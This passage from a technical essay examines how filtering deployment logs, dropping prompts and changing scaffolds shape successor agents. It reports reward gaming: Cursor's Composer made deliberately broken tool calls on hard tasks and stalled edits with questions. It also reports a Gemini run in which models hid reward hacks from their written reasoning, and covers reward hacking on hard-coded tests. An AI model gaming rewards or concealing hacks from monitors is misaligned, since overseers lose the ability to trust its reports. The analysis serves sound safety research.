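The denominator is the share of episodes that survive the filter. If the filter rejects episodes with a rare fault at a lower rate than it rejects episodes overall, that fault becomes more common in the training data. In this example the filter rejects 8.75% of all episodes, so a subtle fault that it caught only 5% of the time would rise from 1% of episodes to about 1.04%.

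The remaining faults may also cost more to repair. If an obvious fault costs the shop $1 to repair and a subtle one costs $20, the average cost per episode falls by only 38%, from 29 cents to 18 cents, although the number of faults per episode fell by 86%.

The developer can easily overestimate the improvement by using the same filter to test the successor. A successor that imitates the kept log perfectly makes faults at the rates in the table. The filter flagged 8.75% of the predecessor's episodes and would flag only 0.64% of the successor's, so faults appear to have fallen by a factor of 14. Faults overall actually fell by a factor of about 7, and subtle faults by a factor of about 1.1. Running the filter on the log a second time doesn't help if it misses the same faults again.

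Real filters also reject good episodes. Suppose users ask the agent to remove a leftover test table in 400 sessions. It deletes the table immediately in 300 of them and asks for confirmation first in the other 100. If the filter wrongly rejects 200 of the immediate deletions as suspicious, 100 sessions of each kind remain. The successor then asks for confirmation half of the time, up from a quarter for its predecessor, although nobody decided to make it more cautious.

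### Broken tool calls at Cursor

In these examples the filter acts on a fixed log. When a model learns from rewards while the filter is running, its behavior can change in response to the filter, as happened when Cursor trained Composer on live use.

Cursor originally discarded examples in which Composer made an invalid tool call. Jackson and colleagues report that Composer then learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because it never received a negative reward for those episodes.

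An example with invented rewards shows how this can happen. Suppose a completed task earns 1, a failed one earns −1, and the model completes hard tasks 10% of the time. An honest attempt at a hard task then earns −0.8 on average, while an episode with a broken call earns nothing because the trainer discards it. Each failed attempt makes trying less probable. Since the probabilities of all actions add up to 1, broken calls become more probable, even though they are never rewarded. On easy tasks, where the model succeeds 90% of the time, honest attempts earn 0.8 on average and broken calls become rarer. Broken calls therefore become concentrated on the tasks that the model would probably have failed.

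Cursor fixed the problem by including broken tool calls as negative examples. In the calculation, a broken call then earns −1, which is worse than what a real attempt earns on average if the model has any chance of succeeding.

The same filter would probably have been harmless in supervised fine-tuning, because a successor that imitates a log without broken calls has no examples of them to copy. In reinforcement learning, however, dropping the episodes that contain a behavior can make that behavior a way to avoid a penalty.

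This complicates the rule of leaving out episodes spoiled by an infrastructure fault. In the training run that Feng described, the model was penalized for network failures and learned to make fewer tool calls. Those episodes should have been left out, because the model hadn't caused the failures. Cursor, however, needed to count Composer's broken calls, because Composer had caused them. A filter that drops every episode with a failed tool call would drop both kinds, so the developer needs a record of what caused each failure.

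Composer's training had another gap, this one without a filter. Part of the model's reward came from the edits it made, and it received no penalty for code it hadn't written, so it learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Cursor does want the model to ask when a request is ambiguous. But because of a quirk in the reward, the incentive to ask never reversed, and the rate of edits would have fallen steeply if Cursor hadn't noticed the problem through monitoring and changed the reward. This is the selective labels problem with the model in the judge's place, since an edit gets a label only if the model chooses to make it.

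Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes such tricks harder to get away with. In a simulation, a model that cheats scores higher, whereas real users notice when their work isn't getting done, so each trick becomes a bug report. Cursor found and fixed both problems, which supports the argument. However, users' complaints can only correct the model if they reach the training data, and Cursor had been discarding the examples with broken tool calls.

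### A penalty on written reasoning

Google observed a related effect in a training run that had no log filter. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes how a penalty for *reward hacking*, in which a model earns its reward without doing the task as intended, was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run that was not part of any production model. During training, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features associated with hacking became 26% more common in its solutions. The share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

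Anyone who monitored only the wording would have concluded that the problem was shrinking. If hacks increased in proportion to those features, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start, and unmentioned hacks rose from about 11 to about 46.

In a comparable run where Google hid the model's thoughts during training, talk of hacking stayed roughly constant. This supports the view that the penalty, rather than ordinary drift during training, caused the change. It is only one comparison between small runs, so the exact size of the effect may not carry over to other models. Google cites this case as a reason it doesn't penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

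The penalty changed the model's weights directly and pushed it away from certain words, whereas a log filter removes finished episodes and leaves the model that produced them unchanged. But both select on a visible sign of the behavior instead of the behavior itself.

Suppose a developer drops every logged episode whose reasoning mentions a shortcut. Out of 1,000 episodes, 100 contain a shortcut, and 11 of those don't mention it, about the share at the start of Google's run. The filter removes the other 89, leaving 911 episodes, 11 of them with a shortcut. An imitator trained on this log takes shortcuts in 1.2% of episodes instead of 10%, so it behaves better than its predecessor, unlike the model in Google's run. But it never mentions the shortcuts it takes, so a person can no longer find them by reading its reasoning.

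### Traits that pass through a filter

A filter can also remove every visible sign of a trait from the data and still let the trait through. Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and called it *subliminal learning*. A teacher model with some trait, such as an obsession with cats, generates unrelated data, and a student model trained on that data sometimes acquires the trait.

In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment to find out when it works. They instructed the teacher in its system prompt to love a certain animal, then asked it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. A filter discarded any answer that was incorrectly formatted or contained anything other than numbers and separators. They fine-tuned the student on 10,000 of the remaining answers, without the teacher's instruction, and asked it questions such as what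 its favorite animal was. Some students named cats and also answered the way a cat lover would.

The filter left no references to cats, because the data contained no words at all. But the instruction had influenced the teacher's choice of digits, which the filter didn't change. Nief and colleagues cite work by Schrodi and colleagues, who traced the effect to *divergent tokens*, the places where the teacher and the student would predict different text. When the trainer left those tokens out of the loss, the effect disappeared. A filter can therefore stop the transfer, but it has to compare the two models' predictions instead of only checking the data for references to cats.

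The effect depends on several conditions. Cloud and colleagues didn't observe it when the teacher and the student came from different base models. It could still occur with deployment logs, since a successor may well start from the same base model as its predecessor.

The training method matters too. Nief and colleagues used *low-rank adaptation* (LoRA), a cheap form of fine-tuning that freezes each of the model's weight matrices $W_0$ and learns only a small correction:

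$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA.$$

$B$ and $A$ are thin matrices, the rank $r$ limits how complex the correction can be, and $\alpha$ sets its size. Before training, 8.9% of answers from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B mentioned wolves. After training on numbers from a teacher model that favored wolves, that share was 1.0% at rank 2, 50.4% at rank 32 and 22.0% at rank 256. The rank with the strongest effect differed between animals, and a preference for dolphins never transferred. The effect disappeared when Nief and colleagues trained all of the model's weights.

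They conclude that subliminal learning is a fragile product of LoRA settings. The evidence is good for the open models they tested, but it is less clear whether the conclusion holds for OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, in which Cloud and colleagues reliably found the effect. Cloud and colleagues trained those models through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. OpenAI doesn't disclose the method the service uses, so nobody outside the company can check whether the same explanation applies.

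The remaining condition is a matching scaffold: the student showed the trait mainly when it was tested with the same system prompt used in training. When Nief and colleagues removed Qwen's default prompt, the share of the model's answers that mentioned wolves fell from 50.4% to 12.9%. They also switched the learned correction on and off at individual words. Applying it only at the word "Qwen" in the prompt restored most of the effect for cats and eagles, and applying it everywhere except at that word removed the effect.

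A trait that a successor picked up from a log could therefore appear in the company's own product, with its familiar system prompt, and be nearly absent when testers call the model without one. Removing the prompt could largely hide the inherited trait, whereas the usual worry about scaffolds is that good behavior disappears with the prompt. Developers looking for inherited traits should test both with and without the prompts from training. The experiments used a forceful instruction to plant preferences for animals, so they don't show how readily a more harmful trait would transfer from ordinary work.

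### The case for filtering

Filtering is still better than training on everything. In the worked example, even a filter that missed most subtle faults removed seven eighths of all faults, without making any of the remaining ones much more common. A successor trained to imitate the unfiltered log would learn to crash the website in 9% of its sessions.

Checking the final result often isn't enough, because an agent can reach the right answer by illegitimate means. Bansal and colleagues think unfiltered production logs routinely contain such trajectories. In the competition that supplied their shopping trajectories, fixed rules score the recommended product, and a language model then reads the whole trace and rates the quality of the reasoning. The model must cite the passages it bases its rating on, and the product's score is multiplied by that rating.

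One filter drops trajectories with a low rating, then malformed ones, then near-duplicates. It then picks one or two of the remaining trajectories per problem, favoring those with more reasoning and tool calls, reworded searches and a step that verifies the result. After training on this selection, a 4-billion-parameter model completed 42.7% of shopping tasks, up from 18.0%. A published model trained by imitation on synthetic data scored about the same (43.6%). The selected training set was a small fraction of one day's output from the competition.

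This shows that a small, carefully chosen set of trajectories can teach a model a great deal. It doesn't show how much the filter contributed, because there was no unfiltered set of the same size for comparison. The same team built the competition that supplied the data, and they acknowledge that the judge's ratings only correlate with good reasoning. Preferring long, orderly trajectories probably teaches the successor to work that way, even on problems with a short solution.

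A developer can get most of a filter's benefits with fewer of its drawbacks by marking rejected episodes and storing them separately. Cursor's fix depended on having the broken tool calls as negative examples. Bansal and colleagues' competition keeps every evaluation and stores the reasoning rating separately from the score, along with the version of the scoring software, so they can apply a different threshold later. They also think the trajectories they excluded, in which the surrounding program made the tool calls, offer the best chance of further improvement.

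The developer also needs the rejected episodes to measure how well the filter works. Suppose the shop's developer carefully inspects all 875 rejected episodes and finds 855 obvious faults and 20 subtle ones. The developer then inspects a random 1,000 of the 9,125 kept episodes and finds 5 obvious faults and 9 subtle ones, which scales to about 46 obvious and 82 subtle faults in the whole kept log. The filter therefore caught about 95% of the obvious faults (855 of 901) but only about 20% of the subtle ones (20 of 102). Because it missed most of the subtle faults, they make up only about 2% of the faults in the rejected episodes, which understates how common they are.

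With only 9 subtle faults in the sample, the true catch rate could easily be anywhere from 15% to 30%, but even at 30% the filter would miss most of them. The inspection has to be more thorough than the filter, for example by running the shop's code on test orders and checking the charges. Inspectors who look only for the signs the filter already uses will miss the same faults.

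## Prompts and information that the successor no longer receives

After choosing which sessions to keep, a developer must decide how much of each one to include in the successor's input. Let $x$ be the user's request and the agent's work so far, $a$ the recorded action, and $z$ the material the scaffold added, such as the system prompt, retrieved documents, notes from earlier sessions or hints. The developer can train the successor to produce $a$ from $x$ and $z$ together, or from $x$ alone.

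Keeping $z$ makes sense if the same scaffold will stay in place. Dropping it saves money, because a long prompt slows the model and uses more computing time at every step. *When Context Returns* (2026) adds that a prompt may expose sensitive instructions to users. Sometimes the developer drops $z$ without deciding to, because the log never stored it.

Suppose the shop has no guardrail, but its system prompt includes the instruction "never delete without asking". In the tempting state, the model asks in 190 of 200 sessions (95%) and deletes the table in the other 10. Without the instruction, it would ask only 50% of the time. The developer filters out the 10 deletions and trains a successor on the rest, starting from the same model. Later, an operator removes the instruction to shorten the system prompt.

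### When the prompt already produces the behavior

Training changes a model only to the extent that its predictions differ from the log. As in the masking example, the gradient on the recorded action's score is $1 - \pi(a)$. If the training examples leave out the instruction, the model starts with a 50% probability of asking, so each recorded question gives a gradient of 0.5 on the score for asking. If the examples include the instruction, the model starts at 95% and the gradient is 0.05, a tenth as large.

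*Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) gives a formula for this. Let $\pi_0$ be the model before training, $C_0$ a neutral context and $C_s$ the same context with an added instruction. The instruction makes a response $y$ more likely by

$$A = \log \frac{\pi_0(y \mid x, C_s)}{\pi_0(y \mid x, C_0)},$$

and training under the instruction has that much less left to teach. In the shop, going from 50% to 100% takes a change of $\log(1/0.5) = 0.69$. The instruction supplies $\log(0.95/0.5) = 0.64$ of it, which leaves 0.05 for the weights.

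*Inoculation prompting* uses this effect on purpose. During training, the developer adds a prompt that asks for an unwanted trait found in the training data, then removes the prompt afterwards. In *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), Tan, Woodruff and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on math answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. When the system prompt during training was "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered ordinary questions in English, often in capitals. When the training prompt asked for capitals instead, the model later answered in Spanish, almost never in capitals.

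Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, applied the method to reward hacking. They trained a small model, Qwen-2-7B, entirely on programs that passed the one visible test by hard-coding its answer. When the training prompts included a request for such programs, the model later wrote more correct solutions and fewer hacks than it did after the same training without the request.

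*Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that Anthropic has used inoculation in training Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, and cites evidence that inoculation protects only partly against reward hacking in reinforcement learning. A related method, *recontextualization*, has the model generate answers under a prompt that discourages misbehavior and then train on them under a prompt that permits it.

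In four of the five cases that Wichers and colleagues examined, prompts that drew out more of the trait before training generally suppressed it better afterwards, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90. In the fifth case, no prompt drew out any hacking from Qwen-2-7B before training, yet inoculation still worked, so a smaller gradient isn't the whole explanation. The model had probably learned during training to connect the hacking with the request for it.

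### Does the same happen to caution?

A system prompt containing the instruction "never delete without asking" is an inoculation prompt for a trait the developer wants. The direct test would be to train a model on cautious behavior with an instruction to be cautious in the prompt, then test it without that instruction. There seems to be no published test of this kind, so the evidence comes from other traits.

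The gradient is the same whether a trait is good or bad, and there is nothing harmful about Spanish. Wichers and colleagues propose a rough formula for any trait. Let $T(M, C)$ be how strongly model $M$ shows the trait in context $C$, $M_0$ the model before training, $M_s$ the model trained under the instruction, and $T^*$ the level in the training data. Then

$$T(M_s, C_0) - T(M_0, C_0) = k\,\bigl(T^* - T(M_0, C_s)\bigr),$$

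where $k$ is the share of the learning that carries over to the neutral context. For the shop, the right-hand side is at most $1.00 - 0.95$, so training would raise the successor's rate of asking without the instruction from 50% to 55% at best.

They checked the formula with GPT-4.1 mini and eight traits, including confidence, empathy and skepticism, and found $k$ close to 1. In one run they trained the model on answers that were both empathetic and playful, with a prompt that asked for playfulness. The model didn't learn to be playful, and it didn't learn empathy either, apparently because asking for playful answers already makes them more empathetic. A prompt can therefore keep a model from learning a wanted trait that the prompt never mentions.

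A model can also learn to show a behavior only when a particular prompt is present, even if the prompt doesn't describe that behavior. Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, trained models under irrelevant system prompts, such as a fact about the rotation of Venus. In several setups, the trained traits were weaker once the prompt was removed, because the models had learned to show them only after that text. Real inoculation prompts weakened the wanted trait as well as the unwanted one in six of nine comparisons. The size of the effect is uncertain, because each data point came from a single training run and irrelevant prompts strengthened the traits in one setup. A company's system prompt could have the same effect, since it is also a fixed text repeated in every session of the log.

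When Riché and Warncke replaced the fixed inoculation prompt with thousands of rewordings, the wanted traits mostly came back, but the unwanted ones often did too. The shop's developer would welcome that side effect, because they want caution to spread. In *Don't Inoculate Everything*, Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) moved 5% of the examples, chosen because they showed only the wanted trait, from the inoculation prompt to an ordinary one. On average over six setups, the model kept more of the wanted trait and showed less of the unwanted one. Repeating those examples under varied prompts until they made up a quarter of the training worked even better.

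Testing can miss a trait that depends on a prompt. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of ordinary chats and code with security holes. Even when 90% of the data was insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of the model's answers to standard test questions were misaligned. When a system prompt asked for answers as a Python string, as in the coding data, 25% of them were misaligned. They also found that inoculated misbehavior returned under prompts that resembled the training prompt, including some with the opposite meaning. If caution works the same way, the shop's successor could pass a test with a reworded version of the old system prompt and still delete tables under a very different one.

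Keeping a safety prompt in the training data can make the prompt less effective. Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning*, trained Meta's Llama 2-Chat on grade-school math and then sent it 400 harmful requests. The table shows how often the model gave a fully harmful answer.

| Training on math | Tested with the safety prompt | Tested without it |
|---|---|---|
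| None | 0% | 2.75% |
| With the safety prompt | 18.08% | 6.83% |
| Without the safety prompt | 1.08% | 11.00% |

After training with the safety prompt, the model was more harmful with the prompt than without it. One likely reason is that the training examples paired the prompt only with helpful answers, never with refusals. Lyu and colleagues recommend training without the safety prompt and adding it back when the model is used. In the shop's log, the rule about deletion is never relevant in 4,800 of the 5,000 sessions. Training on all of them with the rule in place could conceivably make the model less likely to follow it, though coding sessions differ a lot from math problems.

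### Dropping the context on purpose

If the developer removes $z$ from the examples but keeps the actions it led to, the successor learns to act as if $z$ were there. This is *context distillation*. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) described an early version, in which a model without a prompt learns to match the same model with one:

$$\min_\theta \; D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(\pi_0(\cdot \mid x, z)\,\big\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\bigr).$$

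$D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the second distribution is from the first. The model with the context is the teacher, and the model without it is the student. Training on the text of the prompt instead would mainly teach the model to produce similar text.

*Learning by Distilling Context* (2022) showed that the method can transfer instructions, worked examples and step-by-step reasoning. In one experiment, a model first added eight-digit numbers by writing out its working, then learned to give the answer without writing out the steps. Distilling examples worked 9% better than training on them directly when the task was to translate questions into database queries. *Doc-to-LoRA* (2026) extends the idea to documents by storing their contents in a small set of extra weights.

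An old log contains only situations that the teacher reached. *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (2026) avoids this limit by having the student write its own responses without the context. The teacher sees the context and supplies the target probabilities for each token. The method also reverses the order of the two distributions in the divergence.

In all these cases the student can learn what it no longer receives, because the instruction or document is the same every time. "Never delete without asking" appears in every one of the shop's sessions, so a successor trained without it can learn to ask by default. However, *When Context Returns* found that restoring the context after distillation lowered accuracy in most settings tested. An operator who restores the instruction as an extra precaution should therefore test the model again.

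Removing a prompt from the training data can also pass on behavior the developer did not intend. In *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels*, Azarbal, vgillioz and turntrout (2025) gave GPT-4o-mini coding problems in which one of the tests was wrong, along with a system prompt that encouraged it to pass the tests at any cost. The model hacked 28% of the time. They kept only the honest solutions, removed the system prompt and trained the model on what remained. It then hacked more than before, almost as much as a model trained in the ordinary way on only hacks. Hacking fell when they trained on the same solutions but kept the prompt.

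The solutions were honest, but half of the reasoning traces before them mentioned the tests, and about a third included a stated intention to pass them. Without the prompt, the model learned to mention the tests on its own. The data also increased hacking in other OpenAI models compared with ordinary training, so subliminal learning can't account for all of the effect.

### A file name the successor can't know

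Context distillation fails when the dropped material varies from session to session and the successor can't infer it. Suppose users ask the agent to change a shop's tax rate. The setting is in `config/shop.yaml` in 60% of shops, `settings/shop.yaml` in 30% and `deploy/shop.yaml` in 10%. The scaffold puts a directory listing in the context, so the predecessor opens the right file immediately, and all 1,000 logged sessions succeed. The developer then drops the listings to save space.

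| What the agent does without the listing | Opens the right file first |
|---|---|
| Imitates the log perfectly | 46% |
| Always tries the most common location | 60% |
| Lists the directory, then chooses | 100% |

The ideal imitator names each of the three files as often as it appears in the log, so it is right with probability $0.6^2 + 0.3^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.46$. Always naming the most common file would be right with probability 0.6. Listing the directory would solve the problem with one extra command, but no session in the log contains that command because the predecessor never needed it. *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (Vuorio, Fellows and colleagues, 2024) describes the general problem, in which an expert that already has the information never demonstrates how to get it.

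The result would be different if users pasted an error message that included the file's path, because the successor could learn to read the path from the message. If the developer had kept the listings, the successor would have learned to use them. When it had no listing, it would fall back on its earlier training, which may well include listing a directory before editing a file.

### The imitation gap

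Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, give the general theory. The teacher sees the full state $s$ and the student sees only part of it, $o = f(s)$. If the student can represent any policy based on $o$, perfect imitation gives

$$\pi^{\mathrm{IL}}(o) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\pi^{\mathrm{teach}}(S) \mid f(S) = o\bigr].$$

When several states look the same to the student, it learns the average of what the teacher does in them. Weihs and colleagues call the difference between this average and the teacher's policy the *imitation gap*.

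In one example, an agent faces four doors. The first has a code lock and hides a reward of 1. Of the other three, one gives a reward of 2 and the other two give −2 each. The teacher knows which door is best and always opens it. The student doesn't know, so it learns to pick one of the three unlocked doors at random, which earns −2/3 on average. It would do better to learn the code and take the reward of 1, but the teacher never enters the code. Further training with rewards may not help, since the student would have to find a long code by chance.

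Their remedy is to train a second policy that sees only what the student sees and check how closely it can match the teacher in each state. The student imitates the teacher where the match is close and learns from rewards elsewhere. On the shop's log, this check would flag the step where the agent names the file, because no policy can predict that step well without the listing. A developer with only a stored log has no rewards for actions the agent didn't take, but could restore the listing at that step or leave the step out of the loss.

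Language models show the same gap. *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (2026) proves a version of the averaging result for them and measures how much the hidden material helps. In its experiment, two models continued partial solutions on which a 1.7-billion-parameter student had failed. A teacher that could see a reference solution reached the right answer in 77% of cases, against 37% for the student. With an unrelated reference, the teacher reached it in only 32%, so the advantage came from the content of the reference. Training can't give the student that content for a new problem. The paper predicts that imitating the teacher at such points will make the student less certain what to write.

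The student may nevertheless sound more certain. *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (2026) found that a model shown the full solution writes short reasoning that expresses little doubt. A student that copies this style loses the habit of doubting and checking, which it needs when it can't see a solution. A review, *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), reports relative losses of up to 17% for models that reason at length, although the same information helped models tuned to follow instructions. The review suggests ranking hidden information by how far it presupposes the solution. By that measure, dropping a general rule about deletion is fairly safe, while dropping a listing that reveals the file's location is risky.

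### Taking one's own guess as evidence

An agent that guesses a file name can also start treating its guess as knowledge. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) call this a *delusion* in *Shaking the foundations* and illustrate it with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows which box holds the prize always opens that box. A model trained on records of the expert learns that whichever box someone opens contains the prize, which is correct as a prediction about the expert.

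Now the model has to choose. It doesn't know where the prize is, so it picks a box at random, and its own choice then appears in the record it is continuing. From that record it concludes that the prize is certainly in the chosen box:

$$P(\text{prize} \mid a) = 1, \qquad P(\text{prize} \mid \mathrm{do}(a)) = \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

The left-hand probability applies when we see an expert choose $a$. The right-hand one applies when someone without the expert's knowledge chooses $a$, which statisticians call an *intervention* and write as $\mathrm{do}(a)$. The two can differ because an expert's choice reveals where the prize is and a random choice doesn't. They agree if the model can see where the prize is or can infer it from its observations.

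The shop's successor makes this mistake if the editing tool creates a missing file instead of returning an error. In every logged session, the agent named a file, changed the tax rate and correctly reported success. When the successor names `config/shop.yaml`, it has the right file in only 60% of shops, but it still makes the edit and reports success as the logged agent did. Across all three file names, it reports a change that had no effect in 54% of sessions. If the tool does return an error, the error at least shows that the file name was wrong, but the log contains no example of what to do next.

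Ortega and colleagues show that a model can learn to treat its own actions as interventions if its training includes *counterfactual* signals, which show what the expert would have done in the learner's place. A stored log records only what the expert did. A developer can approximate these signals by letting the successor act in a sandbox without the listing and having a model that sees the listing correct it. The corrections teach the successor to respond to an error, but not how to look for the right file, because the correcting model always knows which one it is. Removing the failed attempts behind a correct answer from a log causes the same problem as removing the listing.

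### Removing "never delete without asking"

The table applies these results to the shop, assuming ideal imitation of the 190 sessions in which the model asked. The second row uses the formula from Wichers and colleagues.

| The instruction in the training examples | Asks when the instruction is there | Asks after its removal |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 95% | 50% |
| Kept in all | 100% | 50–55% |
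| Dropped from all | Probably close to 100% | 100% |
| Kept in half, dropped from half | 100% | 100% |

If the developer keeps the instruction in every training example, the successor looks perfect until the operator shortens the prompt. It then deletes the table in 90 to 100 of every 200 tempting sessions, about as often as if the developer had never trained it on cautious behavior. These figures are predictions, and a real model may do better, for example because other parts of its training taught it to be careful with data. Using examples both with and without the instruction looks safest, because the successor then practices asking in both cases.

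A developer who drops the system prompt should also check the recorded reasoning for references to it. If the predecessor wrote "the system prompt tells me to ask first" and that line stays in the training data, the successor learns to cite an instruction it hasn't received.

Permissions are the most dangerous information to drop. Suppose that in another log, 40 of 200 tempting sessions include a note from the scaffold's memory saying that the user has already approved the deletion. The agent correctly deletes the table in those 40 sessions and asks first in the other 160. If the developer drops both the system prompt and the memory, all 200 contexts look alike, and the successor deletes the table in 20% of them whether or not anyone has approved it. The developer can safely drop the standing rule from some of the examples, but has to keep the note wherever it appears.

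## Tool formats and agents moved to a different scaffold

A successor can fail in a new scaffold even if it receives all the instructions and documents it had in training, because they arrive in a different form. This could affect the many business customers who build their own scaffolds.

### What changes from one scaffold to another

Suppose the shop's agent needs to read the tax settings. In one scaffold, it calls a function named `read_file` with the path as a labeled argument. In another, it writes the shell command `cat config/shop.yaml` inside a code block, and in a third, it puts the call between tags. A program parses what the model wrote, and if the text doesn't fit the expected pattern, no command runs. Scaffolds also differ in how much of a result they return, how they order the history, and when they shorten it.

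The KwaiKAT Team's *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026), which describes the training of a coding model, lists three ways in which a model can overfit to a single scaffold during reinforcement learning:

- *Format overfitting*: the model gets used to one way of calling tools, and many more of its calls fail to parse when the format changes.
- *Context-structure overfitting*: the model relies on the order in which the scaffold assembles the history, and behaves worse when the layout changes.
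- *Control-flow overfitting*: the model relies on the scaffold to tell it when to reflect and when to stop, and plans poorly without those prompts.

The KwaiKAT Team doesn't report how large any of these effects is. These effects could change an agent's caution as well as its skill. If the shop's successor learned to ask the user by calling a tool named `ask_user`, it may write the same call in a scaffold that has no such tool. It would then get an error and have to choose from the available actions, which may include deletion.

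A log that stores only text has a related problem. A program that splits the text into tokens again may not get the same tokens the model produced. The KwaiKAT Team found such differences in about 40% of samples from tasks with around 200 turns, and avoided them by recording the model's original tokens.

### A harder scaffold or a poor match

When a model scores lower in a new scaffold, the scaffold may be harder to work in, or the model may be poorly matched to it. One model's scores are consistent with both explanations, so researchers need to compare them with the scores of a second model trained in the new scaffold.

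Peng and colleagues ran this comparison with two coding scaffolds: OpenHands, which has a full set of tools, and mini-swe-agent, which is lightweight and has a minimal set. They collected about 12,000 successful software repairs in each, using the same teacher model and the same source of tasks, and trained one copy of a 30-billion-parameter model on each collection. They then ran both copies in both scaffolds. The table shows the share of SWE-bench Verified tasks each copy solved.

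| Scaffold used in training | Run in mini-swe-agent | Run in OpenHands |
|---|---|---|
| mini-swe-agent | 57.9% | 19.0% |
| OpenHands | 28.0% | 53.5% |

The copy trained in mini-swe-agent lost 38.9 points when it moved to OpenHands, and the copy trained in OpenHands lost 25.5 points when it moved to mini-swe-agent. Since both copies lost points, OpenHands being harder doesn't by itself explain the results.

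Let $Y_{ij}$ be the score of the model trained in scaffold $i$ and run in scaffold $j$, with mini-swe-agent as 1 and OpenHands as 2. The average cost of a mismatch is

$$m = \frac{(Y_{11} + Y_{22}) - (Y_{12} + Y_{21})}{2} = 32.2,$$

and the average disadvantage of working in OpenHands is

$$d = \frac{(Y_{11} + Y_{21}) - (Y_{12} + Y_{22})}{2} = 6.7.$$

The first copy's loss is $m + d = 38.9$ and the second's is $m - d = 25.5$. Scaffold dependence, as defined at the start, is the whole loss. Most of the loss here comes from the mismatch.

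The same base model solved 22.0% of the tasks in OpenHands before this training. Training on 12,000 successful repairs in mini-swe-agent more than doubled the model's score in mini-swe-agent, but left it no better in OpenHands and perhaps slightly worse. Peng and colleagues conclude that the training had tied the model's skills to the format of the tool calls, the structure of the results and the conventions of each turn. They add that the developers of Qwen3-Coder-Next reported a similar effect.

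Their tests of other developers' models suggest that format accounts for much of the drop in performance. Scale-SWE solves 64.0% of the tasks in OpenHands but produced malformed tool calls in both of the other scaffolds they tried, so it had no valid score in either. OpenSWE-32B fell from 62.4% in its usual scaffold to 54.9% in mini-swe-agent and 3.6% in Kimi-CLI, which none of the tested models had seen in training.

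Malformed calls can also make a model look safer than it is. Suppose the shop's successor would try to delete the table in 20 of 200 tempting sessions, but four fifths of its commands don't parse in a customer's scaffold. Only about 4 of the deletions would run. If the customer then improved the parser so that every command parsed, the number would rise to 20 even though the model hadn't changed.

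### Reinforcement learning in four scaffolds

The obvious remedy is to train in several scaffolds. In *Multi-Harness Reinforcement Learning for Coding Agents*, Le, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested how far the gains from such training carry over. They collected attempts at programming tasks in Aider, OpenHands, Qwen Code and SWE-agent, and trained the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B to imitate the successful ones. They then trained it further with reinforcement learning on 5,543 stored attempts from the same four scaffolds. They used a fifth scaffold, a minimal loop called weak-ReAct, only for testing.

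GRPO compares each attempt with others at the same task, so the trainer has to decide whether to compare attempts across scaffolds. Suppose all four attempts at a task succeed in one scaffold and all four fail in another. Comparing attempts only within each scaffold makes every advantage zero, while pooling all eight gives the successes an advantage of +1 and the failures −1. With pooling, the model learns from the difference, but it may partly be learning how to use the first scaffold's tools.

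Le and colleagues trained one model with each rule. Under the separate rule, 55.1% of attempts had an advantage of zero, while under the pooled rule none did. The pooled advantages also contained some information about which scaffold an attempt came from, unlike the separate ones.

| Rule for comparing rewards | Gain in the four training scaffolds | Gain in the unseen scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Within each scaffold | +0.48 points | −0.03 points |
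| Across scaffolds | +0.77 points | +0.13 points |

These gains are relative to the model before reinforcement learning. Even the 0.77-point gain is uncertain, because its confidence interval includes zero after correction for five comparisons. In the unseen scaffold, the 95% intervals run from −0.64 to +0.59 points for the first rule and from −0.65 to +0.92 for the second.

This doesn't show that gains fail to transfer, because the test in the unseen scaffold would probably have missed the 0.77-point gain even if all of it had carried over. With eight attempts per task, the test could reliably detect only differences of about 0.9 to 1.1 points. The models also learned very little in the four training scaffolds, where the untrained model solved 5.55% of tasks on average and the best trained one solved 6.46%.

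The choice of scaffold mattered much more. Averaged over six versions of the model, the solve rate ranged from 2.14% in Aider to 9.27% in OpenHands, a spread of 7.13 points. Most of that spread existed before training, since the untrained model scored 2.59% in Aider and 8.13% in OpenHands. Le and colleagues also compared how often the agent took actions such as searching, editing and testing. They found that the smallest difference between two scaffolds was at least 59 times the largest change caused by reinforcement learning.

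A scaffold that suits one model may be nearly unusable for another. The study ran Qwen3-8B and Seed-Coder-8B, which are similar in size, as their developers had released them, without training them further. OpenHands was the best scaffold for Qwen3-8B, but all 1,000 of Seed-Coder-8B's attempts in it ended in an error. Moving from weak-ReAct to SWE-agent lowered Seed-Coder-8B's score by 4.4 points and Qwen3-8B's by almost nothing. A developer therefore can't rank scaffolds by difficulty once and apply the ranking to every model.

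### Scaffolds that change along with the model

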